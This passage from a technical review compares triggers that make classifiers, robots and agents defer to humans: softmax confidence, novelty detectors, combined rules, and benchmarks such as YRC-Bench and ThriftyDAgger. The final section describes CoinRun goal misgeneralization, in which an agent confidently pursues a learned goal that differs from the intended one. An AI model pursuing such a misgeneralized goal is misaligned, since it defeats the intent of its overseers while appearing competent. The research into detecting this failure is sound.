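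Softmax confidence can also rise when an input contains something foreign. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that an artefact may resemble a pattern the network associates with one diagnosis. A detector that relies on low confidence to flag foreign inputs will then miss the artefact.

### Larger images and later classifiers

Much of this evidence comes from small images and old networks. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, ran a similar comparison on ImageNet with 45 classifiers and eight test sets. No detector consistently beat maximum softmax probability by a significant margin.

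However, the results depended heavily on the classifier. One test set contained paintings, cartoons and sketches of ordinary ImageNet classes. Zhu and colleagues counted how often each detector accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the Mahalanobis distance was wrong on 63% of these pictures and the softmax score on 32%. With SENet154, the distance was wrong on 25% and the softmax score again on 32%. So the softmax score isn't always better under a covariate shift.

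More recent work mostly agrees with the early benchmarks. Liang and colleagues found that scores designed for OOD detection did poorly at selective prediction when the test data had shifted. Shin and Kim write that feature-based detectors consistently do worse than maximum softmax probability at predicting failure. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) ran a small test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where maximum softmax probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for a simple feature distance. With only 250 labelled images for setting the threshold, the softmax score could guarantee an error rate below 5%, but the feature distance could not do so at any coverage.

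The softmax score is not always the best. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score consistently outperformed the others.

### The mix of inputs in the test

A benchmark's designers decide how many of the test images come from new classes, and this can determine which method scores best. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports results for an ImageNet classifier with 76% accuracy, using pictures of textures as the new classes. The energy score, designed for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, combines all the classifier's logits into one number.

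| Score | AUROC, errors on ordinary images | AUROC, new classes | AUROC, both, with equal numbers of ordinary and new-class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.870 |
| Energy score | 0.758 | 0.905 | 0.877 |

The energy score wins narrowly on the mixture. The last column is very nearly a weighted average of the other two:

combined AUROC ≈ w × (AUROC for ordinary errors) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for new classes)

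where w is the share of all failures that occur on ordinary images. With 100 images of each kind, the classifier makes 24 ordinary errors and 100 new-class errors, so w is 0.19. The two scores tie when w is about 0.24, or roughly 76 new-class images for every 100 ordinary ones. If only 10 new-class images arrive for every 100 ordinary ones, w rises to 0.70 and the softmax score leads by about 0.865 to 0.801. Few deployed systems are likely to receive almost as many inputs from unknown classes as from known ones, so a test with equal numbers probably flatters novelty detectors.

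The share of errors a perfect novelty detector catches also depends on how common new-class images are. If a classifier is 93% accurate on ordinary images, the detector catches 100 of every 107 errors when there are equal numbers of ordinary and new-class images, but 5 of every 12 when there are 5 new-class images per 100 ordinary ones.

Comparisons also depend on whether misclassified ordinary images count as familiar inputs that the detector should accept. Zhu and colleagues compared how often the softmax score and GradNorm, a detector that uses the network's gradients, missed new-class images. Under the usual convention, which counts every ordinary image as familiar, the softmax score's miss rate was 27.5 percentage points higher than GradNorm's. When only correctly classified images counted as familiar, it was 16.6 points lower. The usual convention had penalised the softmax score for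 flagging ordinary images that the classifier got wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues removed ordinary errors from their new-class tests, which avoids that penalty. But a novelty detector that ignores ordinary errors therefore scores no worse in those tests, though it would perform worse in deployment.

### Counting every new-class input as an error

All these comparisons count any answer to a new-class input as wrong. That is right for a classifier's labels but less clearly so for an agent that acts on them. A self-driving car that labels an unfamiliar animal a dog may still brake correctly. In the invented example, if treating the fox as a dog does no harm, the distance no longer has any advantage over the softmax score.

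But a new-class error may also cause far more damage than an ordinary one. For example, a program may confidently diagnose a disease it was trained to recognize when the patient has one it wasn't. A measure that counts all errors equally would then underrate the novelty detector. Developers who use these benchmarks to choose a trigger therefore need to know what their agent does after a wrong label, which a test of the classifier alone cannot show.

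### Finding a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared the two kinds of trigger on a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their novelty monitor uses only the image. It measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Their model-based monitor uses the same idea as Outside-the-Box, with boxes around the detector's outputs for runways it located correctly.

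They tested both on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from training, then on corrupted copies. The table gives their results, converted to the share of images rejected and the share of errors caught. A monitor that rejected images at random would catch about the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected.

| Test images | Wrong without a monitor | Novelty monitor: rejected | Novelty monitor: errors caught | Model-based monitor: rejected | Model-based monitor: errors caught |
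|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 96% | 17% | 27% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 22% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 6% |

On uncorrupted images, the novelty monitor did hardly better than chance, while the model-based monitor caught as many errors while rejecting about half as many images. Under defocus blur and heavy noise, the novelty monitor rejected every image and so caught every error. The model-based monitor did much worse than chance under heavy noise, perhaps because noise that disrupts the detector also disrupts the outputs the monitor uses.

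Rejecting everything can be the right decision. In heavy noise the system is wrong on 82% of images, so a pilot should take over. Even in heavy fog, the 29% error rate is far above the 7% threshold in the thousand-task example. The novelty monitor cannot identify which foggy images will cause errors, but it can detect conditions in which errors are common. It misses some of these conditions, though. Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate but hardly changed how often the monitor fired.

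Dario and colleagues chose this monitor because it was simple enough to illustrate the principle, so its results are weak evidence of how well a more elaborate novelty detector would do. They consider their monitors' rate of needless rejections too high for safety-critical use.

### Choosing a threshold before the failures are known

Most of these comparisons average over thresholds, but a deployed trigger uses only one. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how well developers can set that threshold without knowing what will go wrong. They combined three image collections, two networks and four detectors, and tested each combination on nine threats drawn from new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. For each threat, they set the threshold in four ways: on ordinary images alone, with examples of the threat itself, with examples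 of the other eight, and with examples of all nine.

The best thresholds came from using both ordinary images and examples of the actual threat. Studies that tune a detector on part of their OOD test data therefore probably overstate how well it would handle unexpected kinds of input.

Adding the other eight threats did not help. A mixture of unrelated threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers, which can pull the threshold in either direction. When developers don't know the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using only ordinary images and maximising

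√(recall × specificity)

where specificity is the share of correct answers that the trigger accepts. A trigger that rejects everything has a specificity of 0, so it scores 0 here. The more common F1 measure can reward such a trigger if errors are common in the data. In early experiments, maximising F1 led to rejecting every test input in 116 of 864 cases. The maximum of √(recall × specificity) also gave a better balance between missed errors and needless rejections than the conventional threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers.

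This recommendation requires labelled errors on ordinary images, so developers still need a record of failures. It also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. A developer who knows how much harm an error does and how much trouble a question causes would do better to use the deferral rule, if the score can be converted into a probability of failure.

### Results by type of shift

The table lists which score did better at detecting wrong answers. "Softmax" means maximum softmax probability or a close variant.

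| Test inputs | Usually better | Evidence | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Softmax | Jaeger and colleagues; Gogulapati | Some trained scores did better on particular collections |
| Corrupted images and unfamiliar subgroups | Softmax | Jaeger and colleagues | A simple novelty monitor caught more errors than a model-based one under heavy corruption, by rejecting nearly everything (Dario and colleagues) |
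| Paintings, cartoons and sketches of known classes | Depends on the classifier | Zhu and colleagues | Distance did better with SENet154 and much worse with ResNet-50 |
| Foreign artefacts in medical images | Softmax | Anthony and Kamnitsas | Distance was much better at finding the artefacts; some correct diagnoses depended on them |
| New classes | Scores designed for OOD detection | Jaeger and colleagues; *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* | Distance did worse on new classes from wildlife cameras |
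| Ordinary and new-class images together | Depends on the mix | *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* | The energy score led only with about 76 or more new-class images per 100 ordinary ones |

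## Rules that combine novelty and predicted failure

In the image tests, which score worked better depended partly on how many images came from new classes. A trigger can use both kinds of score, but the right weight for novelty depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how often the agent fails on them.

### Deriving the weight

Suppose that a share π of the inputs in deployment are foreign, meaning out-of-distribution, and the rest are familiar. Let g be the density ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), which is 9 if inputs like x are nine times as common among foreign inputs as among familiar ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign is

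w = πg / (1 − π + πg)

If the agent fails on x with probability r_in when x is familiar and r_out when x is foreign, its overall chance of failing is

P(fail | x) = (1 − w) × r_in + w × r_out

Suppose 10% of inputs are foreign, g is 9 and r_in is 0.04. Then w = 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. If r_out is 0.06, the chance of failure is 5%, which is below the 7% threshold from the thousand-task example, so the agent should act. If r_out is 0.90, the chance of failure is 47% and the agent should defer, even though the input is equally novel.

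The formula can also be written as r_in + w × (r_out − r_in), so novelty matters only to the extent that r_out differs from r_in. For new classes, r_out is 1. Under covariate shift, r_out can equal r_in, as with a brightened photograph of a cat that the classifier still labels correctly. The two can still differ if the trigger has only a summary of the input, as in the invented ruler example, where a dog that the classifier got right and a fox that it got wrong had identical features.

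Let t be the threshold in the deferral rule, p_H + c / L. Substituting the formula into the rule and rearranging gives

defer when r_in + [π / (1 − π)] × (r_out − t) × g > t

Novelty counts towards deferring only if r_out is above t. In the example with r_out = 0.06, no amount of novelty can justify deferral, because the chance of failure never exceeds 6%. With r_out = 0.90, the agent should defer whenever g is above about 0.33, which includes some inputs that are more common among familiar data than among foreign data. (This assumes that the human does equally well on both.)

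### Counting every accepted foreign input as a failure

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the best rule for a classifier that should abstain both on foreign inputs and on familiar ones it would get wrong. They minimise

(1 − α) × (error rate on accepted familiar inputs) + α × (share of foreign inputs accepted)

while requiring the classifier to accept at least a certain share of familiar inputs. The best selector accepts x when

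r(x) + [α × tpr_min / (1 − α)] × g(x) < λ

and rejects x when the left side is above λ. The symbols mean:

- r(x) is the classifier's chance of error on x if x is familiar, or more generally its expected loss;
- g(x) is the density ratio, as before;
- tpr_min is the smallest share of familiar inputs that the classifier must accept;
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on accepting foreign inputs relative to making errors on familiar ones;
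- λ is the threshold, which the developer sets so that the classifier accepts the required share.

If many inputs have a score of exactly λ, the selector may have to accept some of them at random.

Suppose tpr_min is 0.9. Input A has r = 0.30 and g = 0.1, and input B has r = 0.02 and g = 0.5. With α = 0.5, the multiplier on g is 0.9, so A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.47, and the selector rejects B first. With α = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1, so A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.07, and the selector rejects A first.

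The rule is linear because each accepted input adds a penalty and fills part of the required share of familiar inputs. Accepting x adds [(1 − α) / tpr_min] × r(x) × p_in(x) + α × p_out(x) to the total penalty that Franc and colleagues minimise, and p_in(x) to the share. The selector should therefore accept the inputs with the lowest penalty per unit of share. Dividing the penalty for x by p_in(x) and multiplying by tpr_min / (1 − α) gives the score in the rule.

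Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues had already derived a rule of the same form, with a limit on the total share of inputs rejected, in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023). This rule reduces to Chow's rule if accepting foreign inputs carries no penalty, and to a threshold on g if only foreign inputs matter.

They also show that confidence alone can rank an input from a new class above one that the classifier is more likely to get right. Suppose a classifier was trained only on cats and dogs, and a picture has a 90% chance of showing a fox, a 9% chance of a cat and a 1% chance of a dog. The classifier divides its confidence between the two classes it was trained on, so it reports 90% for "cat" although it has only a 9% chance of being right. Another picture has a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of a dog. A confidence threshold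 would reject this second picture first, even though the classifier has a 60% chance of being right about it.

Franc and colleagues' formulation penalises the classifier equally for every foreign input it accepts, so it gives no credit for handling unfamiliar inputs well. With a multiplier of 0.9, the input with r_in = 0.04, r_out = 0.06 and g = 9 would score 8.14, and the selector would almost certainly reject it despite a 95% chance of success. It would likewise reject a dark traffic signal that a robotaxi could handle well.

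Setting r_out to 1 in the deferral rule also shows what α stands for. The multiplier on g becomes π × (1 − t) / (1 − π), or about 0.10 if 10% of inputs are foreign and t is 0.07. Franc and colleagues consider it an advantage that their rule doesn't depend on π, which is usually unknown and may change. But a developer who chooses α = 0.5 and tpr_min = 0.9 gives novelty the weight that would be appropriate if nearly half of all inputs were foreign.

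### Why familiar data are not enough

The rule requires an estimate of g, but familiar data contain no information about p_out. Franc and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm with only familiar examples, however many, can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every combination of familiar and foreign distributions. The only exception is the trivial case where all the candidate rules share the same selector.

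Suppose, for example, that familiar inputs fall equally often in two regions, A and B, that the classifier has the same error rate in both, and that the selector must accept at least half of the familiar inputs. The best selector accepts only inputs in B if all foreign inputs fall in A, and only inputs in A if they all fall in B. Either way, it accepts no foreign inputs. But the familiar data are identical in the two cases, and any single selector that meets the requirement must accept at least half of the foreign inputs in at least one of them.

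The full proof uses an earlier impossibility result for novelty detection with a penalty for each kind of mistake. Franc and colleagues choose the penalties so that both problems have the same optimal rule, then show that a nearly optimal solution to their problem would also be nearly optimal for the earlier one. An algorithm that could always learn their rule could therefore always solve the earlier problem, which the impossibility result rules out.

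The theorem does not rule out success when the developer can assume something about the foreign inputs or collect some of them. Franc and colleagues use unlabelled recordings from deployment, which contain a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs. They train a model to tell these recordings from the training data, which gives an estimate of how much more common each input is in deployment. If that ratio is q,

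g = (q − (1 − π)) / π

If an input is 1.8 times as common in deployment as in training, and 10% of deployment inputs are foreign, g is (1.8 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 9. Their method also estimates π from the recordings.

They tested it on an ImageNet classifier with five collections of foreign photographs. The table shows the quantity they minimise, in percent, averaged over all values of tpr_min with α = 0.5. Lower values are better. ReAct is an existing novelty score that needs no foreign data for training.

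| Foreign photographs | Confidence alone | Learned g alone | Confidence and learned g | Confidence and ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (classes close to ImageNet's) | 17.47 | 14.25 | 6.37 | 17.85 |
| NINCO (mostly similar species) | 13.59 | 16.67 | 7.44 | 13.37 |
| Plants | 9.35 | 12.70 | 4.16 | 6.76 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 13.19 | 4.38 | 8.62 |
| OpenImage-O (varied) | 11.05 | 15.65 | 6.48 | 8.77 |

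Combining confidence with the learned ratio cut the score by about half or more in every row except the last, where it fell by 41%. But the learned ratio had the help of recordings that were half foreign photographs, taken from the same collection as the test. ReAct had no such help, and combining it with confidence was slightly worse than confidence alone on SSB-hard and barely better on NINCO.

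Unlabelled recordings can't supply r_out either. They can show that foggy roads have become more common, but someone still has to record whether the car drives safely in fog.

### Two scores with separate thresholds

A simpler combination accepts an input only if it passes both a novelty threshold and a confidence threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, from March 2026, proposes two ways of measuring such a system. DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", is the highest value of

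2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

over all pairs of thresholds. Precision here is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. DS-AURC is the area under a risk-coverage curve that uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage. As in the work of Franc and colleagues, every accepted foreign input counts as an error.

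The table compares confidence alone with confidence plus a nearest-neighbour novelty score. It gives the areas as average error rates. "Near" images resemble the training images and "far" ones look clearly different.

| Training images | Foreign images | Confidence alone | With novelty score | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 20.3% | 19.7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 36.8% | 33.5% | 9% |
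| ImageNet | Near | 24.1% | 22.9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | Far | 9.8% | 7.9% | 19% |

Novelty helped more with distant shifts than with near ones, where the gains were small. Even these gains are optimistic, because the metrics use thresholds chosen on the test results. A novelty threshold that accepts every input reduces the combined rule to confidence alone, so adding the novelty score can never make the measured result worse.

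The paper also tested thresholds chosen in advance, setting them on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 images and then applying them to CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4 with confidence alone, 24.9 with ReAct alone and 26.0 with both. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 27.2, 30.3 and 31.9. Using both scores therefore still gained 1.1 points over ReAct alone, but choosing the thresholds on a different kind of foreign image lost 5.9 points.

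Training the classifier better could help more than adding a second score. With confidence as the only score, a new training method reduced the average error rate on CIFAR-100 to 17.3% for near images and 31.4% for far ones. Both rates were lower than the original classifier achieved with the nearest-neighbour score.

When all inputs are familiar, π is 0 and the formula gives novelty no weight. In practice, adding a novelty signal can make error prediction worse. Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression to predict errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 1,000 examples, 76 of them errors. With two confidence measures as inputs, the AUROC was 0.924. Adding a feature distance lowered it to 0.881. With a guaranteed error rate below 5%, the classifier could answer 81% of test images using all three signals, but 85% using one of the confidence measures alone.

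*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* found a clearer benefit from combining novelty detection with confidence. Its classifier was 80.5% accurate on familiar brain recordings but only 67.5% accurate when the test also included resampled recordings. Using confidence improved accuracy on familiar recordings, and using it with a novelty detector gave the best accuracy across the two conditions.

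### ThriftyDAgger

The combinations so far decide whether to accept a classifier's label. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, apply the idea to a robot that learns by imitating a human and can hand over control during a task. In their main simulated task, the robot has to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. The method works as follows:

1. A human demonstrates the task 30 times, and the researchers train five control networks on different random samples of the demonstrations.
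2. At each step, the robot computes how much the five proposed actions vary. This is its novelty score, a form of ensemble disagreement.
3. Another network estimates the chance that the robot will reach the goal from its current state with its proposed action. Risk is one minus that estimate.
4. The human takes over if either novelty or risk passes its threshold.
5. The robot takes back control when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below a second, lower threshold.
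6. After each attempt, the researchers add the human's actions to the training data and retrain the robot.

The training target for the success estimate is 1 if the robot has reached the goal. Otherwise, the target is 0.9999 times the estimate for the next state, so information about success spreads backwards through the recorded steps.

The developer sets the thresholds from a budget for interruptions. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the level that 1% of previously visited states exceed. In the ring task, novelty triggered a handover on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The lower risk threshold for returning control makes each intervention longer but prevents the robot from handing control back and forth.

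The rule uses a risk score because some familiar states are still difficult. The robot has often seen the ring just above the cylinder, but a small error there can wedge the ring against the side. The rule also checks for novelty because the success estimate, like other failure predictors, can be wrong in states unlike its training data. Hoque and colleagues therefore trust the risk score only in states near those it was trained on, and have the robot hand over control in novel states whatever the score is. In terms of the formula, they assume that r_out is above the threshold because they have no reliable estimate of it.

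The table shows the results of removing each signal. It also includes a version in which the human watched continuously and chose when to intervene. Human actions are those collected during training, after the initial demonstrations.

| Who or what triggers a handover | Ring: success alone | Ring: success with human help | Ring: human actions | Stacking blocks: success alone | Stacking blocks: human actions |
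|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73/100 | 20/20 | 4,153 | 52/100 | 4,196 |
| Risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 2,555 | 8/100 | 1,922 |
| Novelty only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 936 | 31/100 | 841 |
| The human | 57/100 | 20/20 | 1,705 | 56/100 | 2,858 |

Using both signals clearly gave the best result on the ring task, but that robot also received far more human training data, which may explain part of the gain. The amount of data doesn't explain all of it, because the risk-only version collected more than twice as many human actions as the novelty-only version, yet was no better at the ring task and much worse at stacking blocks. The results with human help are also hard to attribute to the trigger alone, because each version had trained a different robot. With only 20 attempts, the difference between 18 and 20 successes could easily be chance.

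Novelty has a second use here, because the human's intervention also shows the robot what to do in a state for which it has no example. If each intervention has a training value v, the deferral rule becomes

defer when p_A > p_H + (c − v) / L

In the thousand-task example, a training value of 3 would lower the threshold from 7% to 4%. The unfamiliar input with a 5% chance of failure is then worth deferring during training, but not afterward. A familiar input with the same chance of failure would probably teach the robot less, so its training value would be smaller and its threshold higher.

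In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and asked for help 7.9 times. With the best competing method in which robots decided when to ask, they completed 5.1 tasks and asked 10.0 times. Under that method, a robot asked for help when it predicted that its action would differ from the human's, which can happen even where the difference is harmless.

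### Novelty and the robot's actions

ThriftyDAgger needs a signal of success to train its risk estimate, and SAFE needs recorded failures. Two more recent methods use only normal data and combine novelty detection with a check on the robot's proposed actions. The robot computes those actions for the unfamiliar scene, so they can provide some evidence of whether it can cope there.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) introduced FIPER, which raises an alarm only if a novelty score and an action-entropy score are both high. The novelty score measures the difference between the outputs of a fixed network with random weights and a second network trained to match it on observations from successful runs. The outputs tend to differ more when an observation is unfamiliar. The action-entropy score is the entropy of many possible action sequences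 that the robot samples for the same observation. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may produce very different actions and still succeed. FIPER sums each score over the last few steps, so a brief spike need not set off an alarm.

Across three simulated and two physical tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.67 for its novelty score alone and 0.74 for its action score alone. Another novelty detector raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. The researchers also tested a rule that raised an alarm when either score was high.

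| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs left alone | Average time of alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are high | Varies with time | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both are high | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either is high | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either is high | Varies with time | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The first and third rows catch almost the same share of failures. Requiring both signals caused fewer false alarms, but requiring only one gave earlier warnings. If a failure has a penalty of 100, a deferral has a penalty of 7, and every alarm arrives in time to prevent the failure, the third row has a lower expected penalty than the first only when the robot would fail on more than about 45% of runs. If the penalty for a failure rises to 1,000, the penalty for a deferral rises to 25, because the human also makes mistakes, and the break-even failure rate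 falls to 22%. Earlier warnings would lower that rate further if some of the later warnings came too late to prevent a failure.

The constant threshold guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate, unlike the simple time-varying one in the table. If each score raises a false alarm on at most 5% of successful runs in familiar scenes, requiring both scores to raise an alarm also keeps the rate at or below 5%. Raising an alarm on either score guarantees only that the rate is at most 10%. Neither guarantee covers successful runs in unfamiliar scenes.

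*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when either signal is high. Its novelty score is a Mahalanobis distance computed from the last layer of a vision-language-action model. Its action check compares successive plans, which overlap because such robots usually plan further ahead than they act. A robot might plan 30 movements, carry out 10, and then make a new plan. The 20 unused movements overlap with the start of the new plan, and a large, persistent difference between them suggests that the robot keeps changing its plan. The action score divides this difference by a measure of the robot's speed, because a 2 cm disagreement matters more during a slow, precise movement. The method needs only one sampled plan at a time and adds about 1–2% to the time needed to compute an action.

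The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for one robot model, π0.5, on six physical tasks. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall, so higher is better.

| Task | Novelty only | Action check only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
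| Mixer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The combination did better than either signal alone on only three of the twelve pairings of task and robot model. In the kitchen task, adding the novelty signal lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.74. But the combination never did worse than the weaker signal, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which one will work. It also tended to give earlier warnings than the action check alone.

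The best way to combine the signals depends on whether they respond to the same failures. In the FIPER experiments, most failures raised both scores, so requiring both to be high removed many false alarms and missed few failures. Seligmann and colleagues found that their action check worked well when the robot moved jerkily, while novelty tended to work better when the robot kept repeating the same failed attempt. A rule that required both signals would have missed many of these failures.

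VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the features look familiar and the plan is consistent, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instructions. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to check whether the robot is doing what it was told.

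## Agents that act over many steps

A robot or software agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, and its trigger runs at each of them, so small error rates compound. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step completes only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its 100-step tasks. A trigger with the same independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt about 63% of the 100-step runs that were going well.

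Timing also matters, because a human who takes over late may no longer be able to prevent the failure. The deferral rule covers this if its probabilities depend on the step t:

defer at step t when p_A(t) > p_H(t) + c / L

Here p_A(t) is the chance that the task fails if the agent takes the next action, and p_H(t) is the chance that it fails if the human takes it. Both allow for later handovers. If a car heading for a flooded road can no longer stop in time, both probabilities are 1, so asking the human is pointless. A trigger that estimates only p_A would still give its highest score at that moment.

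By the same comparison, the agent should take back control when the human no longer lowers the chance of failure enough to justify another step of their time. If each handover is itself disruptive, the agent should wait for a wider margin before switching, as ThriftyDAgger does with its lower threshold for returning control.

### Detection without enough warning

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured how often a novelty detector fires early enough to prevent an accident. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. They changed the task in five ways and ran the arm 100 times with each change. An accident meant dropping the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

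All three of their detectors did well by the usual measure, with an average AUROC of 0.89 or 0.90 for telling steps in the changed settings from ordinary steps. To find out how much warning was necessary, the researchers replayed each accident, freezing the arm earlier each time until the accident no longer happened. The table shows the results for the detector that caught the most accidents in time. This detector predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its novelty score. The counts of accidents caught come from the published rates.

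| Change | Tasks completed | Accidents | Preventable by freezing | Average warning needed | Accidents caught in time | False alarms in runs without accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 14 | 52 | 51 | 13 steps | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 19 steps | 13 | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16 steps | 29 | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 10 steps | 9 | 52% |
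| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20 steps | 20 | 100% |

The three detectors caught 52% to 65% of accidents in time, averaged over the five changes. Some of the misses were due to the response rather than the detectors, because freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents with the moving box. Detection failed more clearly with the heavy box, whose weight doesn't show until the arm tries to lift it. By then there was often too little time left to prevent an accident.

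The false alarms are less harmful than they look, because the arm failed in at least 11% of runs under every change, above the 7% threshold in the thousand-task example. Under that example's assumptions, deferring would have been right in all five settings if a human could take over successfully. But within a setting, the detector barely distinguished dangerous runs from safe ones. With the large box, it raised an alarm in almost every run.

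### YRC-Bench

A less crude response than freezing is to hand control to an expert, for as little as one step, and then take it back. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that can do this in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench ("yield and request control"), has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each environment pairs a novice that has mastered the training tasks with an expert that performs well on the test tasks, which are harder or look different. At every step, the trigger determines whether the novice's or the expert's action is carried out.

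The developer has to build this trigger without running the expert or seeing the test tasks, so Danesh and colleagues simulate the handover on the training tasks. A less-trained copy of the novice stands in for the novice, and the real novice stands in for the expert. They keep the threshold that works best in this simulation. The method still requires knowing roughly how well the novice scores on the test tasks.

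Each step the expert takes carries a penalty of α times the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points over 50 steps, its average is 0.2 per step. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 per expert step, and an agent that hands over the whole task loses half the reward. The final score is the area under the curve of net reward against α, so it covers both small and large penalties.

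The researchers compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 triggers. The methods included always asking, never asking, asking at random, thresholds on five confidence scores, and the one-class novelty detector Deep SVDD with various inputs. For an upper bound, they trained a trigger with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) on the test tasks with the expert present.

No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Confidence thresholds significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, with the largest gaps in the video games and robot tasks.

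The comparison with Deep SVDD is weaker evidence against novelty detection than it appears, because the researchers ran the detector at its default settings and the paper is inconsistent about how they used its score. In the main text, the novice yields control on unfamiliar inputs, but in the appendix it yields when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would mean on familiar ones. This may be only a mistake in the writing, but if the code did the same, the novice yielded control on the wrong inputs.

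To find out what limited the methods, Danesh and colleagues replaced one component at a time. Choosing thresholds by their true performance on the test tasks, instead of in rehearsal, made little difference in most environments. Replacing the thresholds with the trigger learned by reinforcement learning improved results greatly in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a trigger.

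Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its next move, once in an open corridor and once at the edge of a cliff. A confidence threshold treats both cases the same, although a mistake is much harder to correct at the edge. A trigger that also takes the scene as input can learn to ask for help only at the edge. In 15 of the 19 environments, the learned triggers did better with both the raw observation and the novice's internal signals as input than with the internal signals alone.

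The evidence for this diagnosis is fairly good, because even thresholds chosen on the test tasks fell short. But the learned trigger was trained on the test tasks with the expert's help, which a developer in this setting couldn't do. The experiment doesn't show whether a developer could train such a trigger on the training tasks alone. The experts were also programs with a fixed penalty per step, whereas people need time to work out what is happening before they can help.

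### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

An earlier study used one of the video games, CoinRun, to examine agents that pursue the wrong goal. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent can collect it by learning to run right. When the coin is somewhere else, such an agent jumps over it and keeps running. This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in the new setting. It is still good at running and jumping, and the coin's new position doesn't make it less confident.

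Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help from an expert trained on levels with the coin placed at random. They tested five triggers based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, each on 1,000 levels. All five did better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

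Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD. It did barely better than the uncertainty triggers when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal features, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. Asking at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the uncertainty triggers. The researchers suspect that random requests help because they are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake.

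They also trained two triggers directly on the new levels to see how much better a trigger could do. Both far outperformed every other method.

| Trigger trained on the new levels | Asks when the coin is in view | Asks when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Uses the agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

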